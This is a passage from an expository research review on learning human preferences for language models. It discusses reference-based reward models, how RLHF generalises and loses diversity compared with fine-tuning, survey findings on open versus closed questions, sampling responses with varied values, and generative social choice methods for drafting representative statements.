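A reward model can also use an exemplar directly, by measuring how close a response is to it. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model, POLAR, which takes a prompt, a reference response and a candidate response, and returns a score for the candidate.

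Training has three stages. In the first, one language model writes two continuations of a text, a₁ and a₂, and another model writes a third, b. POLAR learns to recognise which two have the same author by minimising

L = −log σ(r(x, a₁, a₂) − r(x, a₁, b))

where a₁ is the reference. This needs no human judgement, so the researchers could use 3.6 trillion tokens of text from 184 models and intermediate versions of models. In the second stage, people rank three responses to each of about 150,000 prompts. The best response becomes the reference, and POLAR learns to score the second-best above the worst. In the third stage, a policy trains on 1.25 million other prompts, and POLAR scores its responses against a reference for each one.

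The references in the third stage came from GPT-4o, o1 and two DeepSeek models rather than from people, which makes sense because the method needs a reference for every prompt. The experiment therefore shows how well a policy can learn from good reference responses, but not whether human exemplars are good enough.

Dou and colleagues also fine-tuned policies on the same prompts and references. The table shows average scores on 20 benchmarks, which cover mathematics, programming and knowledge as well as chat.

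| Starting model | Before training | Fine-tuning on references | Reinforcement learning with POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3 8B | 56.5 | 56.4 | 63.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.0 | 54.7 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64.5 | 65.8 | 70.5 |

Imitating the references barely helped, while using them to score responses raised the averages by 6 to 7 points. Only a small part of this gain came from showing the reward model a reference. For InternLM3, a conventional reward model trained on the same human rankings gave an average of 59.7. Adding references raised it to 60.8, and adding the first training stage raised it to 63.2. Putting a reference in the prompts of two existing reward models made them less accurate on average at predicting preferences, so a reward model apparently has to be trained to use one.

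Scoring answers by their closeness to a single reference can also undervalue good answers of a different kind. Dou and colleagues give the example of summing up the novel *Dune* in one witty sentence. An exact copy of the reference scored 0.5. A different witty summary scored −6.9, only slightly better than the −7.7 for a near-copy that got the plot wrong. Similarly, if the reference for the dog question advises talking to the neighbour, a good answer about mediation could score lower than a mediocre answer about talking. Dou and colleagues suggest using several references per prompt, which would help but make the data more expensive.

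### Which generalises further

Training on exemplars and training on comparisons may also differ in how well they prepare a model for unfamiliar prompts. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, tested this with three versions of LLaMA 7B. The first was fine-tuned on exemplars. The second was the same fine-tuned model, but it generated 16 responses to each prompt and returned the one that a reward model scored highest. The third was the fine-tuned model trained further with RLHF.

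For summarisation, the exemplars were about 120,000 summaries of Reddit posts, and the reward model was trained on about 64,000 human comparisons. The test on unfamiliar inputs used news articles. For instruction following, the researchers used existing models and tested them on two sets of unfamiliar instructions. The harder set combined several steps in one prompt. GPT-4 judged the results.

RLHF beat fine-tuning on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts in both tasks, but it also started from a higher level, so this doesn't show that it generalised better. All three versions lost about the same amount of performance on news articles, and the same was true on the easier unfamiliar instructions. RLHF's performance held up much better than that of fine-tuning only on the instructions with several steps, so the evidence for better generalisation comes mainly from that one difficult test.

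Kirk and colleagues generated 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and found that the RLHF model's summaries were much more alike in wording and meaning than the fine-tuned model's. A measure of how often a model's summaries contradicted each other showed no real difference between the two models. Strengthening the penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model reduced both variety and quality, even though it should have preserved variety. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) likewise reports that RLHF and fine-tuning affect diversity differently, and distinguishes variety in the next token from variety in whole responses.

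We would expect some loss of variety, given the training objectives. Fine-tuning teaches the model to give each answer about as often as people write it, whereas reinforcement learning can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in how often the model gives each answer. Whether this is a problem depends on the use. A chatbot that always gives the more popular advice may please more people but is less useful for brainstorming.

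### Why learning a reward first might help

Swamy and colleagues ask why RLHF often does better than methods such as DPO that train the policy directly on the same comparisons. A reward model can't contain more information about people than its training data does, and the policy's new responses add none. The researchers prove that if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards, and training finds the exact optimum, both methods produce the same policy.

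Their preferred explanation is that judging an answer can be simpler than producing one. One simple rule is enough to check whether an answer about the dog suggests talking before complaining, while writing a good answer takes many decisions about content and wording. With limited data, a learner may find the simple rule more easily than the complicated policy. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that do well by that rule.

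In experiments on summarising Reddit posts, Swamy and colleagues found more support for this explanation than for several others, including that RLHF works only by keeping the policy closer to its starting point. They used the same optimiser for both routes, so a difference in optimisers can't explain the gap. They mostly studied comparisons, but argue that the same reasoning applies to exemplars. If they are right, a reward model learned from exemplars could generalise better than direct imitation, even without any human comparisons.

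*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on the generalisation error of a policy trained with RLHF. With a linear reward and data that cover the relevant features, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the amount of data, so four times as much data halves it. We can't tell from this whether learning from exemplars would do better or worse.

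### Separating three explanations

RLHF could do better than fine-tuning on exemplars because exemplars don't show what to avoid, because people judge text better than they write it, or because the training methods differ. Kirk and colleagues' experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, since the RLHF model had everything the fine-tuned model had, plus thousands of comparisons and a different training method.

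The best evidence that the training method matters comes from DITTO, which used no human comparisons and beat fine-tuning on the same exemplars, so neither the quality of the exemplars nor human judgements of bad answers can explain the gap. POLAR's lead over fine-tuning is larger in scale but harder to interpret, because its reward model had also learned from people's rankings. Dou and colleagues could test whether those rankings explain the lead by training a policy with the version of POLAR that has completed only the first stage.

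But some of the gain does not require reinforcement learning. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 responses from the fine-tuned model and had a reward model pick the best. The results were better than without the reward model and, on summaries, better than with RLHF. The comparisons must have added useful information, but that information could have been about bad summaries or about summaries better than those people had written.

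In Brown and colleagues' experiments, replacing some of the good demonstrations with bad ones lowered performance on three of the four tasks, so a lack of bad examples doesn't seem to have been the main problem. The agent's own behaviour already gave the reward model something to rank below the good demonstrations, which may have been enough.

There is much less evidence on whether people judge better than they write. Writing isn't difficult for simulated demonstrators or for the language models that supplied POLAR's references, so those experiments don't test this. For the researcher who wrote four exemplars and labelled 500 pairs, writing was more useful. But people are experts on their own style, and might do much worse if they had to write a computer program.

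A direct test would give the same group of people the same prompts and equal time for writing and comparing, then train four models:

| Model | Training data | Training method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exemplars | Fine-tuning |
| 2 | Responses that people preferred, without the rejected ones | Fine-tuning |
| 3 | Preferred responses, each paired with the rejected one | DPO |
| 4 | Preferred responses, each paired with a new response from the model | DPO |

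If model 2 did better than model 1, choosing responses would be a better use of people's time than writing them. If model 3 did better than model 4, that would mean it helps to know which responses people rejected. Models 2 and 4 use the same human choices, so a difference between them would come from the training method. The researchers would also need to test all four models on unfamiliar prompts and have people judge the results, because the method that does best on the training prompts may not generalise best.

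## Studies of people: offered options and options they write

Decades before RLHF, survey researchers were comparing offered options with answers people gave in their own words. They asked two similar groups the same question. One group chose from a list (a closed question), much as evaluators choose from a comparison set. The other answered freely (an open question), which is similar to writing an exemplar, though survey answers are usually only a few words long.

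### How a list changes the answers

In an experiment published in 1979, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked people what they would most prefer in a job. One group chose from a card with five answers, and the other had no card. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, report the results:

| Answer | Chosen from the card | Given in people's own words |
|---|---|---|
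| Important work, a feeling of accomplishment | 59.1% | 21.3% |
| Chances for advancement | 17.2% | 1.8% |
| High income | 12.4% | Almost the same |
| No danger of being fired | 7.2% | Almost the same |
| Short hours, lots of free time | 3.0% | Somewhat lower |
| Satisfaction, liking the job | Not on the card | 17.0% |
| Pleasant or enjoyable work | Not on the card | 15.4% |
| Good working conditions | Not on the card | 14.9% |

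Of the people with the card, 99% gave one of its five answers, but nearly 60% of the answers to the open question fitted none of the five.

Showing people the card also changed the relative popularity of the answers listed on it, which should not happen under independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). About 12% of people named high income in both formats, but advancement was much less popular than income without the card and more popular than income with it. If we convert these percentages into rewards using the formula for choices among several options, advancement's reward is 0.33 points above income's with the card and 1.93 points below it without the card.

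Part of the gap may come from how the researchers sorted the open answers. Someone who wants to like their job may mean much the same as someone who picks a feeling of accomplishment. But even together, all the answers about satisfaction and stimulating work make up only 38%, compared with 59% for accomplishment on the card.

Schuman and Presser suspected they had simply written a bad list, so they ran two more experiments with a new list based on the open answers. The new list still covered only 58% of what people said in their own words, and the two formats still gave different percentages for the answers that appeared in both. In another experiment, 61.5% of people picked "to think for themselves" from a list as the most important thing for children to learn, but only 4.6% mentioned it without a list.

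Allowing answers that aren't on the list does little to fix this. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a poll after the 2008 US presidential election that asked which issue had mattered most to people's vote. One group heard five issues and could volunteer another, but only 8% did. In the group without a list, 43% named an issue that was not among the five. The share who named the economy was 58% with the list and 35% without it.

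Krosnick and Presser (2009) conclude in *Question and Questionnaire Design* that adding "other" to a list generally doesn't work, because people tend to keep to the answers they are offered. Their evidence includes a 1987 study by Schuman and Jacqueline Scott. Krosnick and Presser also warn that leaving common answers off a list can change even the order in which the others rank.

Developers should therefore be careful not to assume that the offered answers cover what evaluators want just because few evaluators write their own. Suppose evaluators see four answers to the question about the barking dog, with a box for writing a better one, and hardly anyone uses it. The Pew poll suggests that many of those evaluators would have written something else if they had started with an empty page.

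### Open questions suggest answers too

People answering an open question also choose from a limited set, which depends on what the wording brings to mind, so it would be a mistake to treat open answers as true preferences and closed ones as a distortion. Krosnick and Presser give the example of a question about the most important problem facing the nation. Far fewer people mentioned crime without a list than chose it from one, presumably because people without a list thought of crime as a local problem and didn't consider it.

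Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, show how much the wording matters. They randomly gave each of 906 Americans one of four open questions about the most important or most serious problem:

| What the question asked about | Economy or unemployment | Global warming or the environment |
|---|---|---|
| The country today | 49% | 1% |
| The world today | 32% | 7% |
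| The world in the future | 21% | 14% |
| The world in the future, if nobody stops the problem | 10% | 25% |

A telephone survey of 1,005 people found a similar difference between the first and last wordings, with mentions of the environment rising from 2% to 21%. None of these people were given a list of options. Someone who had only the answers to the first question might have concluded that hardly anyone cared about the environment, when the question had asked about something else.

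The instructions for writing exemplars could have a similar effect. An evaluator asked to write "the most helpful answer" about the dog may think of practical steps, while one asked to write what a good friend would say may think of sympathy. A learner that treats both texts as choices among all possible responses would infer that the two evaluators have different preferences, even if they have the same one. The order of tasks also matters. Pew reports that people answering an open question often mention topics raised by earlier closed questions, so a developer who wants both kinds of feedback should probably ask for the exemplar before showing any responses.

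People also "satisfice", a term Krosnick and Presser use for settling on the first acceptable answer instead of looking for the best one. This is more likely when the question is hard, when people have little practice with the topic, and when they aren't motivated. Evaluators who compare a set of responses may pick the first decent one, which the developer can correct for by shuffling the order. Evaluators who write their own response may settle for the first decent idea that comes to mind, and the developer can't control the order in which ideas occur to them.

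Kalton and Schuman mention indirect evidence that a well-constructed closed question, which lists the possible answers, sometimes gives more valid answers than an open one for classifying people and for describing how their views relate to other characteristics. Silber, Zuell and Kuehnel (2020), in *What Can We Learn From Open Questions in Surveys?*, read the experiments by Schuman, Presser and Scott as showing that both formats produce reasonable and informative data, though the results sometimes differ.

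Silber and colleagues' own study examined the reasons people gave for not voting in the 2013 German election. Before the election, 30.4% of those who didn't intend to vote blamed the selfishness of politicians and parties, and 10.0% mentioned circumstances such as illness or lack of time. After the election, 10.5% of non-voters blamed selfishness and 26.5% mentioned circumstances. The two surveys asked different people, and someone who fell ill on election day could not have predicted it, which may explain some of the difference. Still, Silber and colleagues warn that a written reason may be a justification people make up after giving an automatic answer. The same could happen when evaluators explain why they chose one response over another.

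Schuman and Scott concluded from their experiments that researchers should give up trying to measure preferences, or even their ranking, in an absolute sense, and should look instead at changes over time and differences between groups. *What Single Polls and Their Marginals Tell Us (Or Not!)* (Moore, 2012) recounts the dispute that followed. Eleanor Singer objected that a change over time still depends on a particular way of asking. Schuman replied that hundreds of experiments had found relationships between variables to be much more robust than overall percentages. But these relationships can also depend on the question's format. In the job experiment, men were more likely than women to value pay and advancement when they chose from the card, but not when they answered in their own words.

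If Schuman and Scott are right, this is a problem for RLHF, which turns overall percentages into rewards. A developer who wants to know whether people in Brazil and France prefer different answers could follow their advice and compare the two groups on the same comparison sets. But a developer training a single policy for everyone needs to know which answer ranks first, and comparing groups doesn't show that.

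### Adding people's own ideas to the list

A wiki survey lets people choose from a list and add to it. Salganik's *Wiki surveys* describes one that New York City's government ran in 2010 to gather ideas for making the city greener. It started with 25 ideas from the mayor's office. Visitors saw two at a time and picked the better one, for as many rounds as they liked. They could also submit their own ideas, which joined the pool if the mayor's office approved them. Over about four months, 1,436 people gave 31,893 responses and submitted 464 ideas. Eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas came from participants.

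The participants' ideas weren't necessarily better on average. Participants submitted almost 19 times as many ideas as the mayor's office, so they would probably have supplied most of the top ten by luck alone. Two of the office's 25 ideas (8%) reached the top ten, compared with under 2% of the participants' ideas. But the city was looking for the best ideas, and a closed survey of the original 25 would have missed eight of the top ten.

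RLHF could work in a similar way. If one evaluator's exemplar recommends the city's mediation service, the developer can add that exemplar to other evaluators' comparison sets. Only one evaluator then has to think of the service for the others to be able to judge it. This avoids much of the choice set misspecification that exemplars can cause. It is harder for a chatbot than for a city, because the developer has to build a separate pool of ideas for each prompt.

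Schuman and Presser, quoted in Effortmark's *Book review*, accept that careful pilot work can often replace open questions, except when the meaningful alternatives are too many or too complex to present. Answers from a language model are such a case, so developers depend heavily on the process that selects the few responses evaluators see.

### What 21 models leave off the list

The options usually come from a language model answering the same prompt several times. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested whether these responses differ in ways that matter to people. They recruited 15,000 people through the polling company YouGov, with nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

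The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing. Each participant saw a random 20 of them, in a local language, and chose among four responses to each. The researchers selected three of the responses by hand, so that two expressed opposite values and one was balanced. The fourth was a default answer from the model Llama 3.3 70B.

For 70% of the prompts, the responses differed along one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in the World Values Survey. One dimension runs from traditional values, such as religion, to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, such as physical and economic security, to self-expression. If a user writes about coping with a loss, for example, one answer might draw on the user's faith and another might mention only that healing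 takes time.

Zhang and colleagues scored each choice 0 for the traditional or survival response, 0.5 for the balanced one and 1 for the secular or self-expression one. They left out choices of the default answer and averaged each person's scores on each dimension. In every country the most common scores were near the middle, but many people leaned clearly in each of the four possible directions.

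The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely. A judge based on GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced response and scored it on the same scale. On the hand-selected responses, the judge was right 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the language and dimension. In English, almost all the models' average scores were on the secular and self-expression side. The bias was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi.

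The models' English answers matched only 41% of human preference scores. Zhang and colleagues calculated this figure by finding the lowest model score on each of two dimensions and counting the people who scored at least that high on both. It measures how much of the range of human scores the models covered, not how many of the answers people liked. The measure is fairly generous to the models, because a single model with a low score is enough to extend the range.

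Some of the variation among people must be due to chance. A participant saw about 14 prompts on these two dimensions, or seven for each if they were evenly divided. If everyone had picked at random among the three selected responses, about a quarter of people would still have scored below 0.35 or above 0.65 on a given dimension. Chance makes people look more divided than they are and probably lowers the 41%, but it doesn't explain why the models lean the same way.

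### Sampling responses that differ

The usual way to get varied responses is to raise the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each word. Zhang and colleagues found that this did not reliably make the values expressed in the responses more varied. At a temperature of 1, averaged over the models, only 15% of sets of four responses included at least one that expressed traditional values, and 30% included at least one that expressed survival values. Evaluators with traditional values therefore usually could not choose a response that reflected their values.

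Zhang and colleagues suggest negatively correlated sampling to keep similar responses from filling the same set. They ask the model once for four responses that "represent diverse values", instead of asking it four times for one response. They don't mention religion, security or any other particular value in the instructions. The share of sets with at least one traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival response rose from 30% to 53%.

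We can estimate how many ordinary samples this would replace. If each response has the same chance p of being traditional, and the model generates them independently, a set of four contains at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)⁴

This is 15% when p is about 4%. Reaching 60% with independent samples would take 23 responses per prompt, far more than an evaluator can compare. The number would be even higher in practice because p varies between prompts, and some prompts would almost never produce a traditional response.

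The researchers also tested whether models could learn from the more varied sets. They took prompts from PRISM, a dataset with a demographically balanced group of annotators and responses from 21 models. They tried to steer models toward each of the four values with four methods: instructions in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO. With ordinary samples, including PRISM's original responses, the tuned models beat the untuned ones about as often as chance would predict. With negatively correlated samples from a single model, they won about 70% to 90% of the time.

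A model judge, not people, labelled the data for these training experiments. The results therefore show that the ordinary sets lacked the information needed to learn these values and that the new sets contained it, but not that real people's choices would have taught the models as well. A judge looking for traditional values applies that criterion to every prompt, whereas a religious person may want a religious answer about grief and an ordinary one about travel.

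Negatively correlated sampling also makes it harder to guarantee that a single reward model will learn the right ranking. Gölz and colleagues proved that RLHF can do arbitrarily badly when the two responses in a pair depend on each other, as they do here. Evaluators will often compare a traditional answer with a secular one but rarely with another traditional answer, so a mediocre traditional answer could get a high reward for beating weak secular ones. Adding some independently sampled pairs would help reveal such mistakes.

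Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of responses, so researchers can estimate how divided people are about a set. Many annotators took part in several conversations, so researchers can also study whether one person's choices are related. People explained their choice in writing for 44% of the annotations. In these explanations they can mention what all the responses lacked, though some explanations may be justifications after the fact.

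### When a choice reflects no stable preference

People will pick an option even if they have no opinion. Kalton and Schuman describe two experiments about proposed laws that hardly anyone could have heard of. About 30% of people gave an opinion, but this fell to 10% or less when the question offered "no opinion" as an answer.

Moore gives a more everyday example, from two polls about expanding bicycle lanes in New York. In the first, which gave an argument for each side, 59% were in favour and 35% against. In the second, pollsters simply asked whether people favoured the expansion, opposed it or had no opinion, and also measured how strongly they felt. This time 23% were in favour, 21% were against and 56% had no meaningful opinion. The wording differed in several ways, so we can't attribute the whole change to the "no opinion" option, but most people in the second poll clearly didn't feel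 strongly either way.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that RLHF datasets contain many choices of this kind. They distinguish four things that an evaluator's answer could reflect:

- A non-attitude, where the person has no preference and answers because the task requires it.
- A constructed preference, which the person forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind.
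- A measurement problem, such as evaluators interpreting "helpful" in different ways.
- A genuine preference, which stays fairly stable over time and when the wording changes.

To tell these apart, developers could repeat some questions in a later session, reword them, or change the order of the responses. These checks would miss some problems. For example, an evaluator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will answer consistently, even if other evaluators interpret the word differently.

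Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent annotators in PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets of human judgements. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

Purely random answers would not usually cause effects this large. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A about the dog to answer B, but 30% of evaluators choose at random. A then wins 64% of comparisons instead of 70%, and its lead in reward falls from 0.85 to 0.58, but it stays ahead. A reversal requires errors that tend in one direction, which is what Ghafouri and colleagues report. But removing people can also reverse a majority simply because those people held different views from the rest. Someone torn between two values may be less consistent than someone with simple views, so filtering by consistency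 would give the person with simple views more influence.

Ghafouri and colleagues expect people to have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and they accept that a constructed preference can carry useful information. If an evaluator picks A in 75% of contexts, a reward model can reasonably learn a weak preference for A. The problem is more serious for political, moral and unfamiliar questions, where developers also most want varied responses. Four answers with different values give people a real choice, but for someone who has never thought about the issue, that choice may depend mostly on the wording.

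Evaluators with no opinion may still produce exemplars, because a paid evaluator has to write something. Their lack of conviction is harder to detect in a fluent paragraph than in a random click. If an evaluator compares the same two responses twice and chooses differently, the inconsistency is obvious, but if they write two different answers to the same prompt, both could be good expressions of one preference.

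### Choosing among all possible statements

In the procedures so far, people either choose from a list or write their own answer. In generative social choice, a language model instead searches all possible statements for those that best represent the opinions people have written. Fish and colleagues use it to produce a slate, a short list of statements that together represent a group. The procedure relies on two kinds of query to a language model:

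- A discriminative query takes a person i and a statement α, and returns uᵢ(α), a prediction of how well the statement captures that person's view.
- A generative query takes a group of people and a number r, and writes the statement whose r-th highest score within the group is as high as possible.

The number r controls how widely acceptable the statement has to be. If r is 1, the query can return a statement that one person loves and everybody else rejects. If r is the size of the group, the query looks for the statement that maximizes the satisfaction of whoever likes it least.

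Suppose ten residents write about what the city should do about barking dogs, and we want a slate of two statements, each representing five people. Six residents want free mediation between neighbours, and four want fines for the owners. The procedure works as follows:

1. Ask for the statement with the highest fifth-highest score among all ten residents. This might be "Offer free mediation", which six of them like.
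2. Assign the statement to the five people who like it most, and set them aside.
3. Repeat the process with the remaining five people, one of whom wants mediation and four of whom want fines. The query now has to satisfy all five, so it might return "Offer mediation first, and fine owners who refuse it".

Nobody had to write or even think of the second statement. The four people who want fines don't get their own statement because they are less than half of the group.

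Fish and colleagues prove that this procedure satisfies a condition they call balanced justified representation. For n people and k statements, each statement represents n/k people, rounded up or down. The condition rules out any group of at least n/k people for whom there is a statement α and a score θ such that everyone in the group gives α at least θ but gives their own assigned statement less than θ.

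The reason is easiest to see when n/k is a whole number, such as 20 for 100 people and five statements. Suppose such a group existed, and consider the first round in which the procedure assigned one of its members to a statement. Everyone in the group was still available at the start of that round, so at least 20 available people gave α a score of θ or more. The generative query would then have returned a statement, either α or another, that at least 20 available people scored θ or more. The member assigned in that round was among the 20 who liked the statement most, so that member must have given it at least θ, which contradicts the assumption.

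This covers every possible statement, not just those that somebody has proposed, but it requires both queries to give perfect answers and the language model to read everyone's opinions at once. Fish and colleagues prove that no procedure using only shorter queries can guarantee balanced justified representation, unless it makes exponentially many of them or people's preferences have some helpful structure. With enough structure, the procedure can work with random samples of people, and the sample size doesn't depend on how many people take part.

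### Did the statements represent people?

Fish and colleagues tried the procedure on opinions about abortion policy. They collected written answers from 100 US residents, produced a slate of five statements, and showed it to a new representative sample of 100 people. They matched equal numbers of these people to each statement, and 84 felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented by their assigned statement. Only one person gave a rating below "well", the middle of the scale.

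Using new participants was a good test, because the language model had not read their opinions. But they were rating statements they were given, and the survey experiments suggest that many people will accept a good offered answer that they would not have given themselves. The ratings show that people found the statements acceptable. If the queries are accurate, the mathematical guarantee adds that no better statement existed, which ratings can't show.

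In an earlier pilot, hundreds of participants gave their views on how far chatbots should adapt to each user's tastes. The pilot also produced five statements, which Fish and colleagues describe as faithfully representing the US population's views. The question suits the method because it affects how developers should handle disagreement among users. However, the statements are about policy, and a developer would still have to turn them into training data or instructions for a model.

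In a 2025 extension with Niclas Boehmer as lead author, Fish and colleagues replaced the fixed number of statements with a limit on the total length of the slate. If 100 people share a limit of 100 words, each person controls one word, and a 20-word statement needs 20 supporters. The procedure starts by requiring the highest level of approval. It generates a short statement, counts the people predicted to approve of it at that level, and adds it to the slate if they control enough words to cover its length. Otherwise, it tries a longer statement. When no length works, it lowers the required level of approval and starts again.

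The new procedure prevents a small group from taking up too much of the slate. Suppose nine people hold one opinion and a tenth holds the opposite. Giving each opinion one statement of equal length would represent everyone, but a reader would think the ten people were evenly split. The procedure instead requires nine tenths of the text to represent the nine people.

The extension also allows for mistakes by the language model. A discriminative query can be off by up to β approval levels. A generative query can return a statement that has only a fraction γ of the best statement's support, and whose supporters like it somewhat less than required. The researchers also found that GPT-4o often writes fewer words than it is allowed, so they compare its statements with the best among somewhat shorter ones. The guarantee weakens as these errors grow, because a neglected group must then be larger,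 or prefer the alternative by a wider margin, to have a valid complaint.

They tested their implementation, PROSE, on drug reviews and on suggestions for improving a city from the online platform Polis. It did better than four simpler methods on both satisfaction and proportionality in all four tests. However, the texts came from existing datasets, so the people who wrote them did not judge the slates, and the measured satisfaction depended on a language model's predictions.

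### Letting people rank the drafts

The Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024, looks for one statement that a whole group can support. Participants write their opinions, a fine-tuned language model drafts statements based on them, and the participants rank the drafts. The system also learns reward models that predict people's preferences. Fish and colleagues report that it uses a voting rule by Markus Schulze to combine rankings of the drafts, and that participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators.

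If one statement beats each of the others by a majority, Schulze's rule picks it, as a maximal lottery does, so an unpopular draft can't change the winner. The result still depends on how well the model turned the opinions into candidate statements.

The Habermas Machine would probably look for a compromise that all ten residents could accept, such as mediation first and fines for those who refuse. Generative social choice would instead give the five strongest supporters of mediation a statement of their own. A single compromise is more useful if the city has to adopt one policy or a chatbot has to give one answer, but a slate of statements shows more about where people disagree.

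### What people judge and what the model guesses

All these hybrids let people choose options the organisers did not think of. They differ in how much of the judging people do.

| Procedure | Source of the options | What people judge | What a model or algorithm decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki survey | Organisers and participants | Random pairs | How to score ideas from a limited number of comparisons |
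| Community Alignment | A language model told to vary the values | Sets of responses | Which differences in values to include |
| Habermas Machine | A language model that has read people's opinions | Drafted statements | Which statements to draft, and which drafts people are likely to prefer |
| Generative social choice | A language model that has read people's opinions | The finished slate, in a follow-up survey | How much each person would like any statement, and which statement is best |

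Relying more on a model saves participants a lot of work. If 100 participants each rated 50 possible statements, they would make 5,000 judgements. A discriminative query can replace each judgement, and a generative query can search through statements that nobody has time to read. Participants only need to write their opinions once.

Researchers can easily check how accurate the discriminative queries are by showing people new statements and comparing their ratings with the model's predictions. Fish and colleagues did this in their first study and found that the predictions were accurate. But high average accuracy can hide errors about particular groups. The model may fill in what someone didn't write with what people like them typically believe, which is most likely to be wrong for people with unusual combinations of views. It will also return a score for someone who has no opinion.

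Generative queries are much harder to check. Measuring γ exactly would require knowing how much support the best possible statement has, but people use the query because they don't know that statement. Researchers can compare the model's statement with others that people or models have written, but this can only show that it is the best of those. Zhang and colleagues found that 21 models rarely offer traditional answers unless someone asks for variety, so a model searching for a statement on behalf of traditional participants may also miss the one they would like most. Having their written opinions in the prompt should help, but how much it helps needs to be tested.

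Organisers could keep most of the savings and still have people make the decisions that matter most. In the example with 100 people and five statements, slightly misjudging someone who loves or hates a statement makes little difference. Errors matter more for people near the cut-off of 20 supporters, and for a rival statement with almost the same predicted support. Those people could rate the two statements themselves. They could also see a few other participants' original texts, in case one of those participants said it better than the model did.
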